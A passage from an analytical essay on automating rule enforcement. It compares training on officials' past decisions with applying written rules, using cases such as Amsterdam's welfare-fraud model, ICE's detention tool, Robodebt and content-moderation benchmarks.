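The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but harder on Dutch applicants by the last, because a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. The measures conflict because the two groups had different shares of applicants who counted as worth investigating. Calculated from the table, these shares were about 47 percent for Dutch applicants and 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. When the shares differ this much, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another.

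Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations equally. That is reasonable, but every measure except the first relies on officials to decide which flags were wrong. If staff were too quick to find non-Dutch applicants suspicious, the 60 percent is too high and the tests understate the bias.

On the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones. Caseworkers had wrongly investigated women more often than men, but non-Dutch applicants appeared to fare slightly better than Dutch ones. So a model trained on officials' judgments can have a bias that the officials' ordinary screening lacks. This may be because the cases selected for investigation in the past differ from the full range of applications.

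The city tried to remove the bias by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants who had been worth investigating and more to those who had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. If *k* of *n* similar applicants have the label and the weights are *w* for those with it and *u* for those without it, the model's estimate changes from *k*/*n* to

*wk* / (*wk* + *u*(*n* − *k*)).

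If 60 out of 100 applicants are labelled, giving them a weight of 0.8 and the other 40 a weight of 1.2 would reduce the estimate from 60 to 50 percent. In Amsterdam, reweighting almost closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in the test data. But it also made the model worse for full-time parents, whom the model was already more likely to flag wrongly.

From June to August 2023, Amsterdam used the reweighted model on real applications. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 percent more often than men. The number of investigations mostly went up, while the chance of finding an application that deserved investigation hardly changed. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

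Lighthouse Reports thinks the extra investigations came from setting the threshold for flagging too low, which would have been easy to fix. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only three months. But the result suggests that equal error rates in one set of applications do not guarantee equal error rates in the next. Because Smart Check had replaced the normal screening, nobody could say whether caseworkers would have done better in the same months.

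### Adjusting an immigration tool to fit its users

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used a computerized Risk Classification Assessment since 2012 to help decide whom to detain. The tool adds up points for danger to the public and risk of fleeing, then recommends a decision, which a supervisor can override. Evans and Koulish published its scoring rules in *Manipulating Risk* (2020) after a freedom of information lawsuit. The agency gave them no documents showing what evidence the points were based on.

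Under the original rules, a charge added 2 to 7 points depending on its severity, but any arrest for drunk driving or domestic violence added 7, even without a conviction. A total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high, so a single drunk-driving arrest put someone in the medium category.

ICE told supervisors to override the tool when it conflicted with local detention policy. In 2014 and 2015, ICE changed the scores for some offenses and moved the thresholds, so some characteristics that had meant low danger now meant medium. The tool also began to recommend release or bond in fewer situations and left more of them to supervisors. Evans and Koulish report that these changes reduced how often supervisors overrode the tool.

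If so, ICE manually moved the tool's output closer to what officials were already deciding, as training on a log of their decisions would. Fewer overrides could make the tool look more accurate, although ICE had learned nothing new about who flees or commits crimes. A rule-guided system can drift toward past practice in the same way if its owners treat its disagreements with staff as faults in the rules.

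Overrides do not explain every change. Evans and Koulish found that ICE also replaced many of the flight-risk factors with factors tied to its enforcement priorities. ICE removed the tool's option to recommend bond in 2015, according to The Intercept (2020), and its option to recommend release in 2017. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* quotes the Department of Homeland Security as saying it made the 2017 change to match an executive order on immigration enforcement. The 2017 change was a political decision from above that did not require any record of past cases.

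The tool also influenced the officers. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, a 2025 article, examines this influence using the tool's sudden loss of the option to recommend release. Officers could still release people, but releases fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent. A model trained on the later decisions would therefore learn partly from the officers and partly from the tool that advised them.

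### When a biased record can produce a fairer tool

Supporters of risk tools can reply that a biased record need not produce a biased model, provided the model predicts something that officials do not decide. Suppose judges release 80 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B, although 15 percent of each group would miss court if released. A model trained on the judges' decisions will reproduce the gap in release rates. But if the judges' harshness toward group B has nothing to do with individual risk, 15 percent of the released defendants in each group will miss court. A model trained on those outcomes will treat the groups alike, although it will have fewer records for group B.

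*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* develops this argument formally and shows that noise, or inconsistency in officials' decisions, can be useful. Inconsistent officials sometimes accept people they would usually reject, and the results can show that the usual rejections were mistaken. The larger the bias, the less noise a model needs to start correcting it. Removing the bias completely takes extreme conditions, so in most cases the model should only reduce it.

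New York's bail data support the argument. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants to the disparate impact of judges' decisions, meaning unequal treatment of people with the same risk. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, a suitably designed policy based on their model reduced missed court dates, the number of people in jail, and the percentage of African Americans and Hispanics in jail. Judges might not follow such a tool, so the actual gains could be smaller.

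A model can still discriminate if the recorded features mean different things for different groups. For example, a prior arrest is weaker evidence about a Black defendant if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show that a bail model discriminates when its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who have the same potential for misconduct. They used the near-random assignment of New York judges to estimate and remove these differences, which also made the predictions more accurate.

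That method needs officials who disagree. If every judge jails a certain kind of defendant, there is no record of how such defendants behave when released, and no statistical adjustment can fill the gap without further assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes using the officials' own decisions as labels in such cases, when there is reason to think their consistency comes from expertise. But officials who share a bias are also consistent, so it is still necessary to tell knowledge from bias.

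The outcome itself also has to be trustworthy. A missed court date is fairly close to a plain fact, but a rearrest depends on where police patrol, and the label "investigation worthy" was an official's opinion. Rotterdam had better data than most agencies because it checked some recipients at random, which showed how often ordinary recipients broke the rules. Other agencies could adopt random checks too. But Rotterdam trained its model on those cases together with cases from tips, themed investigations and the model's own referrals.

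## Can a written rule decide a case by itself?

An agency that distrusts its enforcement records could ignore them and work from the text of its rules. How well that works depends on how far the text can decide cases by itself. Legal philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, and researchers later tested it on programmers, lawyers and paid annotators.

### No vehicles in the park

H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in a 1958 article, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart thought that general words have a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases, in which someone has to make a choice. In *The Concept of Law*, he called this feature of rules open texture and gave two reasons why better drafting cannot remove it. Drafters can't foresee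 every combination of facts, so their own aims are also partly unsettled. The people who banned vehicles wanted a quiet park, but they may never have considered how much quiet they would give up for a child in an electric toy car.

Hart's view suggests designing an AI enforcer to apply the text in core cases and send penumbral cases to a person. It also limits what a legal realist can claim, because an official who lets an ordinary car into the park has made a mistake, no matter how many colleagues do the same.

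Lon Fuller replied in the same year that even the core depends on a rule's purpose. Suppose a town wants to mount a working truck from the Second World War in the park as a memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, yet Fuller doubted that anyone could say whether the rule forbids it without asking what the rule is for. He also imagined a rule against sleeping in railway stations. One passenger, waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., has fallen asleep sitting upright. Another man has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Fuller suggested that a judge who fined the second man and let the first go would not have misread the rule.

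The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer later defended the text in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008). He argued that the truck shows only that a clear rule can give a bad result, and that a rule would not constrain officials if they could set it aside whenever they disliked the result. On this view, someone has to supply an answer about the toy car because the text gives no clear one, but the text does give an answer about the truck, and anyone who dislikes it can ask the council for an exception.

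Ordinary people seem to notice both a rule's text and its purpose. Garcia, Chen and Gordon (2014), in *The letter versus the spirit of the law*, asked 81 adults to imagine driving on a road with a 55 mph limit, some at 57 mph and others at 87. Another 61 adults saw a photo of a car parked across a painted line and imagined it was theirs. In one version the car stuck out towards a wall, and in the other it blocked part of the next space.

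| Case | Said it was illegal | Said it violated the law's intention | Said they should get a ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 mph in a 55 zone | 75% | 40% | 0% |
| 87 mph in a 55 zone | 90% | 100% | 88% |
| Parked over the line, towards a wall | 87% | 52% | 52% |
| Parked over the line, into the next space | 93% | 97% | 97% |

Most people agreed about what was illegal, which fits Schauer's view that the text has a meaning of its own. Whether they wanted a ticket depended much more on the rule's purpose, as Fuller would expect. But purpose did not fully determine their answers. Half of those in the parking group who saw the car by the wall thought it deserved a ticket, even though the researchers had told them the rule was there to prevent obstruction and double-parking. The samples were small, and people had a reason to be lenient because they were judging their own imagined conduct.

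### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

A speed limit looks like a rule with very few unclear cases. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti tested that in *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013). They recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave 52 programmers the data and the speed limits on the route. Each programmer worked alone on a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. The programmers were third-year computer science students at the West Point military academy and had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). The researchers told one group to follow the letter of the law and another to follow its intent. They gave a third group a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked.

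The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose the sensor takes a reading every second and the car spends ten minutes above the limit, in three separate stretches. A program that treats each reading as an offense issues 600 tickets, one that treats each stretch as an offense issues three, and one that allows a tolerance of 10 mph may issue none.

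The researchers built some of this variation into the experiment by giving the groups different instructions. But an instruction to "follow the letter" still leaves several questions about a speed limit unanswered. The programmers had to decide whether continuous speeding is one offense or many, and whether a longer stretch of speeding is a more serious offense. They also had to decide how to treat hills, where the car sometimes exceeded the limit even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

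The phrase "over 65 mph" is precise, but it does not define how much driving makes up one violation. Legislators had little reason to define this when an officer with a radar gun took a reading, stopped the car and wrote one ticket. Police practice filled the gap without anyone noticing. Even the imaginary system that tickets all 1,000 speeders once each relies on that practice to count violations.

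Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that when the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no. The exception said she would agree if she could build in a back door for herself.

The students had no legal training, so a police force with good lawyers would probably get less variation. The researchers recommended a careful software specification and rigorous testing, and warned against leaving such choices to outside contractors who have no authority to make rules. That advice suits people who favor written rules, since a specification is also a written text. But whoever writes the specification decides whether ten minutes of speeding leads to one ticket or 600, and a legislature may never see that specification.

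The same four researchers later raised a problem that a specification would not solve. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote some laws on the unstated assumption that officials would enforce them leniently. Suppose speeding carries a $200 fine and police catch one violation in a thousand. The average cost of a violation is then 20 cents. If a machine catches every violation, the cost rises to $200 although nobody has changed the law. They propose that an agency automating one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep some inefficiency at another, for example by having people review the cases. A legislature could also reduce the fine, which would be easier to defend than deliberate inefficiency, but it would first have to recognize that the old amount was based on patchy enforcement.

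### Coding the same statute separately

Recent research questions the older view that coding a law is largely a matter of literal translation, according to Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024), who coded an Australian financial statute. One way to test that view is to have several people code the same provisions independently.

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) had three legally trained research assistants each turn the same parts of Australia's Copyright Act into code. The assistants had already worked together on a larger coding project. In the first week, they coded four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. In the second week, they coded three other sections after a two-hour meeting to agree on a list of key terms. For each pair of coders, the researchers counted the terms and rules the two had in common and divided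 this by the average number the two had written. They repeated the comparison after tidying up spelling, tenses and the structure of some rules.

| Average similarity | Week 1, as written | Week 1, tidied | Week 2, as written | Week 2, tidied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms | 4% | 40% | 58% | 85% |
| Rules | 0% | 17% | 1% | 39% |

The measure compares how people wrote the rules, not what the rules decide, so the zero is less alarming than it looks. If one coder wrote "if A or B, then C" and another wrote "if A, then C" and "if B, then C", their similarity would be zero, although the two versions agree in every case. Much of the difference was harmless in this way. For "research or study", for example, one assistant used a single term where another used eight narrower ones.

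Other differences could matter. One section gives the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" control over the commercial rental of sound recordings of that work. One assistant made "not a computer program" a condition of the right. Another wrote a general rule granting the right, plus an exception for computer programs that overrides it. Witt and colleagues regard both versions as technically sound. But in the logic they describe, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. If nobody has established whether a work is a computer program, the second version grants the right but the first does not. The assistants therefore gave different answers, perhaps unintentionally, about who must prove the point.

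The meeting seems to have helped a great deal, but the assistants coded different sections in the two weeks, so some of the improvement may come from differences between the sections. With only three coders, the percentages are also weak evidence of how other teams would do. Some difficulties remained that no meeting could resolve in advance, because they depended on the facts of future cases.

Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether the finished programs gave correct answers. They asked 15 teams to turn part of the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that advises people on which debts bankruptcy will not cancel. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers chose a passage that is partly clear and partly vague. Courts agree that each debt needs a separate assessment, so someone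 who owes child support may still be able to cancel a medical bill. But bankruptcy does not cancel student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship", and courts use two competing tests for that.

Most of the tools gave incorrect legal advice and applied standards that were too harsh, even when the team included a law student. Teams made mistakes even on the clear part of the statute. Several concluded that a fraudster could escape all debts by taking out a student loan. One programmer said this didn't seem right but thought the text meant it. Another looked up "dependents" and found a definition from tax law, which differs from the one in bankruptcy law. The computer scientists spent a median of 7 minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. The participants did not recognize the errors in their finished tools.

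The teams took about three hours on average, including a warm-up task, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large companies with long schedules and proper testing. The errors also differ from the ones Hart had in mind. Courts agree on how the list of debts works, so the text did decide those cases for a reader who knows bankruptcy law. But a programmer who had only the text could not learn that background from it.

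### Judging facts and judging violations

A defender of written rules might suggest that annotators report only whether certain features are present and that software apply the rule. Balagopalan and colleagues tested this approach with four invented codes based on real ones. Each code lists three features, and an item violates the code if it has any of them.

| Code | Features that violate it | Extra violations when software applies the rule |
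|---|---|---|
| Office or school dress | Much bare skin; text or pictures; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| School meals | High sugar; a lot of fried food; too little fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
| Dogs in an apartment building | Large; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |
| Online comments | Negative remarks about race, religion and similar traits; threats; obscenity | Under 8 points |

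For each code, the researchers collected 2,000 photos or comments and recruited annotators online. Twenty people gave factual labels for each item, answering yes or no for each feature without seeing the code. The researchers counted a violation if any answer was yes. Another 20 people gave normative labels. They read the code, said whether the item violated it, and then marked the features that justified their answer. Each condition produced 40,000 judgments per code.

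In all four settings, factual labels combined with an if-then rule produced more violations than people found when asked directly, though the two methods should logically give the same result. The last column of the table shows the average gap between the methods in the share of annotators whose answers amounted to a violation. The two methods gave significantly different labels to 37.8 percent of the meals, and to 63 percent of the meals whose features people disagreed about.

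The result for online comments is weaker. Only 3.5 percent of comments differed significantly, and a test at the usual significance level can flag up to 5 percent of items by chance when there is no real difference. The average shift was still significant, but it is hard to identify particular comments that people would judge differently.

Some of the gap could come from mistakes adding up across questions. If an annotator mistakenly answers yes to 5 percent of questions about features, three independent questions produce at least one mistaken yes for 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent, of harmless items. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people who judged violations also marked 11 of the 12 features less often.

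In a third condition, annotators labelled features after learning about the setting, for example that the clothes were for an office or school. Their labels still differed significantly from the normative ones, so knowing more about the setting does not alone explain the difference. The results did not change significantly when annotators were asked whether an item complied with the code instead of whether it violated it, or when they were asked about the features before the violation.

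Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they are judging someone. A mistake about sugar misdescribes a meal, whereas a mistaken finding of violation may harm a person. Suppose an annotator thinks there is a probability *p* that a feature is present, and that a false accusation is *c* times as bad as a missed violation. Accusing has an expected cost of *c*(1 − *p*) and not accusing has an expected cost of *p*, so it is better to accuse only if

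*p* > *c*/(1 + *c*).

The threshold for finding a violation is one half if a false accusation is as bad as a missed violation, and two-thirds if it is twice as bad. With the higher threshold, an annotator who is 60 percent sure that a breakfast is high in sugar would answer yes when asked whether it is high in sugar and no when asked whether it violates the rule, without contradiction.

If this is right, the codes lacked a standard of proof. A drafter could add one, but the gap was more than twice as large for some codes as for others, so a single adjustment would probably not fit them all. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since the researchers did not measure how bad people thought each mistake was.

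### Harsher labels, harsher models

The researchers then trained models on each set of labels, using a standard image classifier for the photos and a small language model for the comments. They tested every model on new items, treating the normative labels as the correct answers. In all four settings, models trained on factual labels were less accurate and wrongly reported violations more often.

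Training on factual labels instead of normative ones reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or throwing away 50 to 95 percent of the data. For the comments, moving to a larger language model improved accuracy by about 2 percent, while training the smaller model on normative labels improved it by 5.5 percent. Results for the comments varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact figures matter less than the overall pattern.

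Testing against normative labels assumes that those labels are right. Balagopalan and colleagues defend the choice by arguing that these systems are meant to automate human judgments, but they leave open whether people ought to judge this way. A strict school could reply that the annotators were too lenient about fried food and that the factual labels applied its policy correctly. But it could say this only if it had decided how much fried food is "a significant amount", which the invented code never specifies.

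The experiment is good evidence that fact-finding cannot be fully separated from rule application, at least when the features call for judgment. People answer even the factual question "Is this dog large?" differently when a yes means that the dog has to leave. An agency therefore cannot assume that its software is neutral just because its staff supply only the facts.

Officials' past decisions may still be unsound. The annotators had the code in front of them, and each label combined the answers of 20 people, whereas a decision log usually has one decision per case. Logged decisions can also be lenient for worse reasons than giving people the benefit of the doubt, such as food inspectors' fatigue late in the day. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest collecting new judgments under controlled conditions instead of copying historical ones.

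### Robodebt

The best-known failure of automated rule enforcement is Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. In 2023, a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

Australian law based a person's benefit on what they earned in each fortnight. The tax office's records generally gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. Before Robodebt, when that total did not match the income a recipient had reported, staff looked into the difference and could ask employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the difference themselves, sometimes years later. If they did not, the system divided the total evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average.

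As a simplified example, suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit, then has no income for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 in each. The system averages the year's earnings of $26,000 to $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to $50. It therefore claims an overpayment of 13 × $450, or $5,850, although the worker owes nothing.

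More generally, if *b*(*y*) is the benefit for someone who earns *y* in a fortnight, the lawful total was the sum of *b*(*y*) over the fortnights of the claim, using the actual income in each. Robodebt used *b*(*ȳ*) for every fortnight, where *ȳ* is the average income. The two totals agree when income is steady, but when it varies, averaging can overstate or understate the benefit. Someone who claims all year and earns $0 and $200 in alternate fortnights should lose $50 in every second one, but an average of $100 produces no reduction. The people most exposed to false debts were those who worked for part of the year and claimed for the rest.

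Witt and colleagues recount that the government raised hundreds of thousands of erroneous debts, and that a class action led to a settlement worth more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars. The judge called the scheme a "massive failure in public administration".

Robodebt is poor evidence against following the written rules, because the rules required fortnightly income figures and the software did not use them. A program that followed the rules would have required the missing figures and, without them, reported that a debt could not be established. Supporters of learning from past decisions can still fairly point out that the staff's checks were better than the formula that replaced them. A model trained on the staff's decisions might have learned that a mismatch in the tax data often has an innocent explanation.

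Robodebt therefore mistranslated the law, as the bankruptcy teams had, but not innocently. The Royal Commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the legislation. Research that Escher and colleagues cite attributes the haphazard design to officials' wish to be tough on welfare and save money. The written law also helped end the scheme. In 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, which it could hardly have done if its officials' decisions had been the only standard.

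### Amending the rule

People who favor written rules say that a bad result, in cases like the truck and the 600 tickets, is a reason to amend the rule. The council can make an exception for memorials. A legislature can define continuous speeding as one offense and publish a tolerance for hills. A school can replace "high sugar" with a number of grams per serving.

Amending the rule works best for problems that recur, because one amendment then settles many later cases. It does less for the first driver who receives 600 tickets, who needs someone with the power to cancel them before the legislature acts. Amendments also have open texture. If an amendment makes continuous speeding one offense, someone has to decide whether a driver who drops below the limit for two seconds has started a new one. A drafter can specify a number of seconds, which may be enough for speeding, but it is hard to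 see what number could define a word like "aggressive" in a rule about dogs.

Amending a rule can also make a bad result lawful. If Australia's parliament had changed the law to allow averaging, the casual worker in the example would really have owed $5,850. But the government would first have had to propose the change in public, and someone could have worked through a similar example before the first letters went out.

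## Content moderation tests of rules against past decisions

In content moderation, researchers can give the same model the written rules, past decisions or both, and see which input brings its decisions closest to those of moderators. Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran this experiment with two models, Jev and Laya, in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Both are system one models, which read instructions and text as a language model does but choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing one. They can follow a new rule or learn from a new example without retraining.

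### The same model with rules, precedents or both

Most of the test cases come from PluRule, a collection of paired Reddit comments. In each pair, a moderator told the author of one comment that it broke a particular rule. The other comment came from the same discussion and got no such reply. The model must pick the broken rule or answer "no rules broken". A system that always answers "no rules broken" scores 50 percent.

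The precedents were the five most similar comments that software found in the same community, each shown with the moderators' decision. Mazzoni and Failla tested the six communities with the most data, then PluRule's official test set, which covers nearly 2,000 communities. They also used sentences that annotators had labelled under the 41 parts of Facebook's hate speech policy. The table shows how often Jev, the stronger model, gave exactly the right answer.

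| What Jev received | Six large communities | Wider Reddit test | Facebook policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 52.7% | 48.4% | 29.4% |
| Precedents only | 72.5% | 58.3% | 50.9% |
| Both, with every rule as a possible answer | 65.1% | 53.6% | 51.6% |
| Both, with only the precedents' rules as possible answers | 71.1% | 58.2% | 50.8% |

Precedents alone did best on Reddit, but partly because they came with a shorter list of answers. When given the rules, Jev had to choose among everything the community prohibits, whereas with precedents only, it chose among the rules broken in those five cases, plus "no rules broken". Suppose a community has eight rules, and the precedents are two spam violations and three acceptable comments. Jev can then answer only "spam" or "no rules broken". If the new comment is acceptable, Jev can no longer make seven of the eight possible false accusations, but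 if the comment broke a different rule, Jev cannot get the answer right.

On the wider test, the short list made Jev lenient. With precedents only, it cleared 90.0 percent of acceptable comments but found the right rule for just 26.5 percent of violations, and its score of 58.3 is the average of the two. With rules only, it found the right rule for 35.3 percent of violations but scored ten points lower overall. Judging by how PluRule divides its data, about 40 percent of the test pairs come from communities with no precedents to retrieve. In those cases, Jev with precedents only can answer nothing but "no rules broken", which is right exactly half the time.

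A fairer comparison is between the full list of rules and the same list with precedents added. The precedents raised Jev's accuracy by 12.35 points in the six communities, 5.20 on the wider test and 22.20 on Facebook's policy. With longer versions of the same material, the gains fell to 11.7, 4.4 and 16.9 points, still too large to be chance. On the wider test, precedents also raised the share of violations for which Jev found the right rule from 35.3 to 43.9 percent, so they did not simply make it more lenient.

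In the six-community test, precedents could come from almost any other case in the community, including cases decided after the comment in question, which a live system would not have. When Mazzoni and Failla took precedents only from PluRule's training data, the gains were still 11 to 13 points, but that data is not limited to earlier decisions either.

Adding the text of the rules to the precedents, with the short list unchanged, did not help. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six communities and barely changed elsewhere. One reason may be that the precedents already included the names of the rules, and a name like "No spam" conveys most of the rule's content. But when Mazzoni and Failla replaced the names of Facebook's policies with arbitrary codes, Jev's accuracy rose slightly, to 52.5 percent. Jev did about as well with five coded examples alone as with the examples and the whole policy.

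The written policy still helped Jev identify which part of it a sentence violated. Jev picked the right part for 54.3 percent of violations with the full policy and precedents, compared with 40.7 percent with the coded examples. Five examples can illustrate at most five of the policy's 41 parts.

### A weaker model gains less

Laya used the same precedents much less effectively. When Mazzoni and Failla added them to the full rules, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points in the six communities and rose by 1.4 on the wider test. It improved more on Facebook's policy, from a very low 6.2 percent to 15.5 percent. With the rules alone, Laya had flagged every sentence as a violation.

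In another test, the models had no written policy and judged whether tweets were offensive. Five labelled examples reduced Laya's accuracy from 74.5 to 52.9 percent, because it began calling far more tweets offensive. Jev's accuracy rose from 69.7 to 74.0 percent. An agency therefore can't assume that precedents will improve its model, and two models are too few to show which kinds benefit.

Jev also gave a confidence score with each answer. In the six communities, with rules and precedents, 45 percent of its answers had a score of at least 80 percent. Of those, 79.5 percent were correct, compared with 65.1 percent of all its answers. A platform could use such scores to decide which cases a person should review, though about one in five of the high-confidence answers would still be wrong. Only 2 percent of Laya's answers had a score that high, and about half of those were wrong.

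### How PluRule matched comments to rules

Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) built the *PluRule* collection from about 9 million comments that moderators had posted in their official role. Software compared the meaning of each comment with the community's rules and kept only close, unambiguous matches. A language model then checked that the moderator was announcing a violation and not just discussing a rule. After further filtering, 13,371 violations of 2,885 rules remained.

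Three of the researchers checked 100 moderator comments by hand, and the software had matched 96 of them to the right rule. This is good evidence that the labels record which rule the moderator cited, but not that the moderator was right to cite it. The other half of the data is even less certain, because a comment counts as acceptable if no moderator replied to it, and moderators miss some violations.

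Kachwala and colleagues gave several models each community's rules but no past decisions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, scored 57.7 percent. Adding the surrounding discussion, the original post and labels for who was speaking improved its score by less than 3 points. It did better on rules that vary little between communities, scoring 69 percent on civility and 63 percent on self-promotion. It scored 43 percent on rules about low-effort comments and 44 percent on rules about relevance, both worse than always answering "no rules broken". What counts as low effort depends on what a community's members expect of one another, which a one-line rule rarely explains.

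Even so, GPT-5.2 scored 55.0 percent when given only the comment and the rules, while Jev scored 53.6 percent with the full rules and precedents. A model that is better at applying rules can therefore beat a weaker model that also has precedents. Neither study gave GPT-5.2 any precedents, and newer models may do better with or without them.

The age of the data puts the rules at a disadvantage. The comments date from 2005 to early 2023, but the rules are the ones in force in November 2025. A model working from the written rules may therefore apply one that has changed since the moderator's decision, while precedents come from the same archive as the decision the model has to predict. The matching step limits this problem by dropping moderator comments that don't resemble any current rule. Moderators also tend to remove serious violations without explanation, so PluRule probably contains too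 many mild ones, which give a model less evidence.

### Training on removals

Builders can train a model on thousands of past decisions instead of showing it a few. In *SLM-Mod*, Zhan, Goyal and colleagues (2024) trained small language models separately for each of 15 popular subreddits, using 8,000 comments per subreddit. Moderators had removed half of these comments, and the removals came from a collection by Chandrasekharan and colleagues. The best small model matched moderators' decisions on 77.9 percent of new comments. GPT-4o, a much larger model without this training, matched 65.8 percent when given the rules.

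The small models also had the rules in their prompts. The study therefore compares rules plus training on decisions with rules alone, using different models for each, and does not show how well training on decisions would work without the rules.

The small models found more of the removed comments, but their flags were less reliable. On average, moderators had removed 85.5 percent of the comments flagged by Command R+, another large model, about 8 points more than for the best small model. This difference matters more in practice than in the test, where half the comments were violations. Zhan and colleagues cite an estimate of about 5 percent for popular subreddits. At that rate, 1,000 comments would include 50 violations. Based on its average results, the best small model would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag about 209 of the other 950, so only one flag in six would be correct.

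GPT-4o's score may also be unfairly low. The comments date from May 2016 to February 2017, but the researchers downloaded the rules from Reddit years later. If a subreddit had changed its rules in the meantime, GPT-4o was applying rules that did not exist when the moderators made their decisions.

Zhan and colleagues also tried adding two or four comments, along with the past decisions on them, to the large models' prompts. GPT-4o improved only slightly or got worse. However, they picked the examples at random, whereas Mazzoni and Failla picked the most similar ones, and a past decision about spam is unlikely to help a model judge an insult.

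A model trained on past decisions can still work in new communities. *Asking For It* (2025) describes models trained on moderation logs from Reddit and Lemmy, a network of independently run forums. The models also receive a community's full rules whenever they make a decision. They did better than earlier systems and handled communities and rules that were not in their training data well, which suggests they had learned something about applying rules in general. CoPE learned this skill without any platform's moderation log.

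### Seeing the evidence but misapplying the rule

A model can recognize everything relevant in a post and still reach the wrong decision, because rules affect one another. A policy may prohibit graphic images but allow them in news reports, or prohibit them only when someone shares them to celebrate violence. *RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 2,166 combinations of images and text. It divides the published policies of platforms such as Meta and YouTube into 93 small rules and records how they interact, such as when one rule overrides another or applies only if another does.

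| Task | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Identify which small rules a case meets | 69.3 | 91.2 |
| Identify how the rules interact | 64.8 | 86.7 |
| Say whether there is enough information to decide | 64.5 | 88.9 |
| Decide a case correctly for every audience and purpose | 35.4 | 84.2 |

The first three rows are F1 scores averaged over the possible answers, and the last row is a percentage of cases. LLaVAGuard, a model trained to detect unsafe images, shows the problem most clearly. It had the best score of any model, 83.7, at recognizing the kinds of content that the rules mention, but scored only 4.7 at working out how the rules interact.

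The last task gave models the same image and text with different audiences and purposes, such as a medical lesson or a page for children. Some models did fairly well on each version separately, but none got every version right in much more than a third of cases.

More than half of the cases lack information that the policy requires, so the right response is to ask for it. Models often failed to detect that information was missing. When they were given the policy already broken down into individual rules, the model that benefited most improved by only 5.5 points, and GPT-5.4 did worse. Supporters of written rules therefore can't blame all of these mistakes on badly organized policies. The models date from early 2026 or before, so some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since then.

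### When the decision log is the answer key

The Reddit tests treat the moderators' decision as the correct answer. In one PluRule case, from a forum about Santa Monica, California, a user arguing about a hotel told another user "You must work for Dell" and then called Dell a "right wing a-hole". The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills. GPT-5.2 chose a rule about respecting other users and got no credit. Its reasoning was poor because it focused on the insult to Dell, who was not a user in the discussion. But accusing another user of secretly working for someone is arguably disrespectful, so its answer is defensible under the rules.

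Tests against past decisions can also count a log-trained model's correct flags as errors. On the debating forum changemyview, users award a "delta" to commenters who persuade them, and a rule forbids misusing it. The small models flagged comments such as "!delta rip" that moderators had left up, and the test counted these flags as errors, even though moderators had removed nearly identical comments in the training data. Zhan and colleagues concluded that the models were right and that the moderators had perhaps missed the comments they left up.

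Scoring a system by how often it agrees with moderators can be misleading. Suppose moderators made 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and 150 were wrong under the written rules. A system that applies the rules perfectly would agree with the moderators 850 times and score 85 percent. A model trained on the moderators' past decisions might agree with them 900 times and score 90 percent. If those 900 decisions include all 150 mistakes, the model applied the rules correctly only 750 times. If its 100 disagreements were all on decisions the moderators got wrong, it applied the rules correctly 950 times. The model gets the same score in both cases, and that score is higher than the perfect system's.

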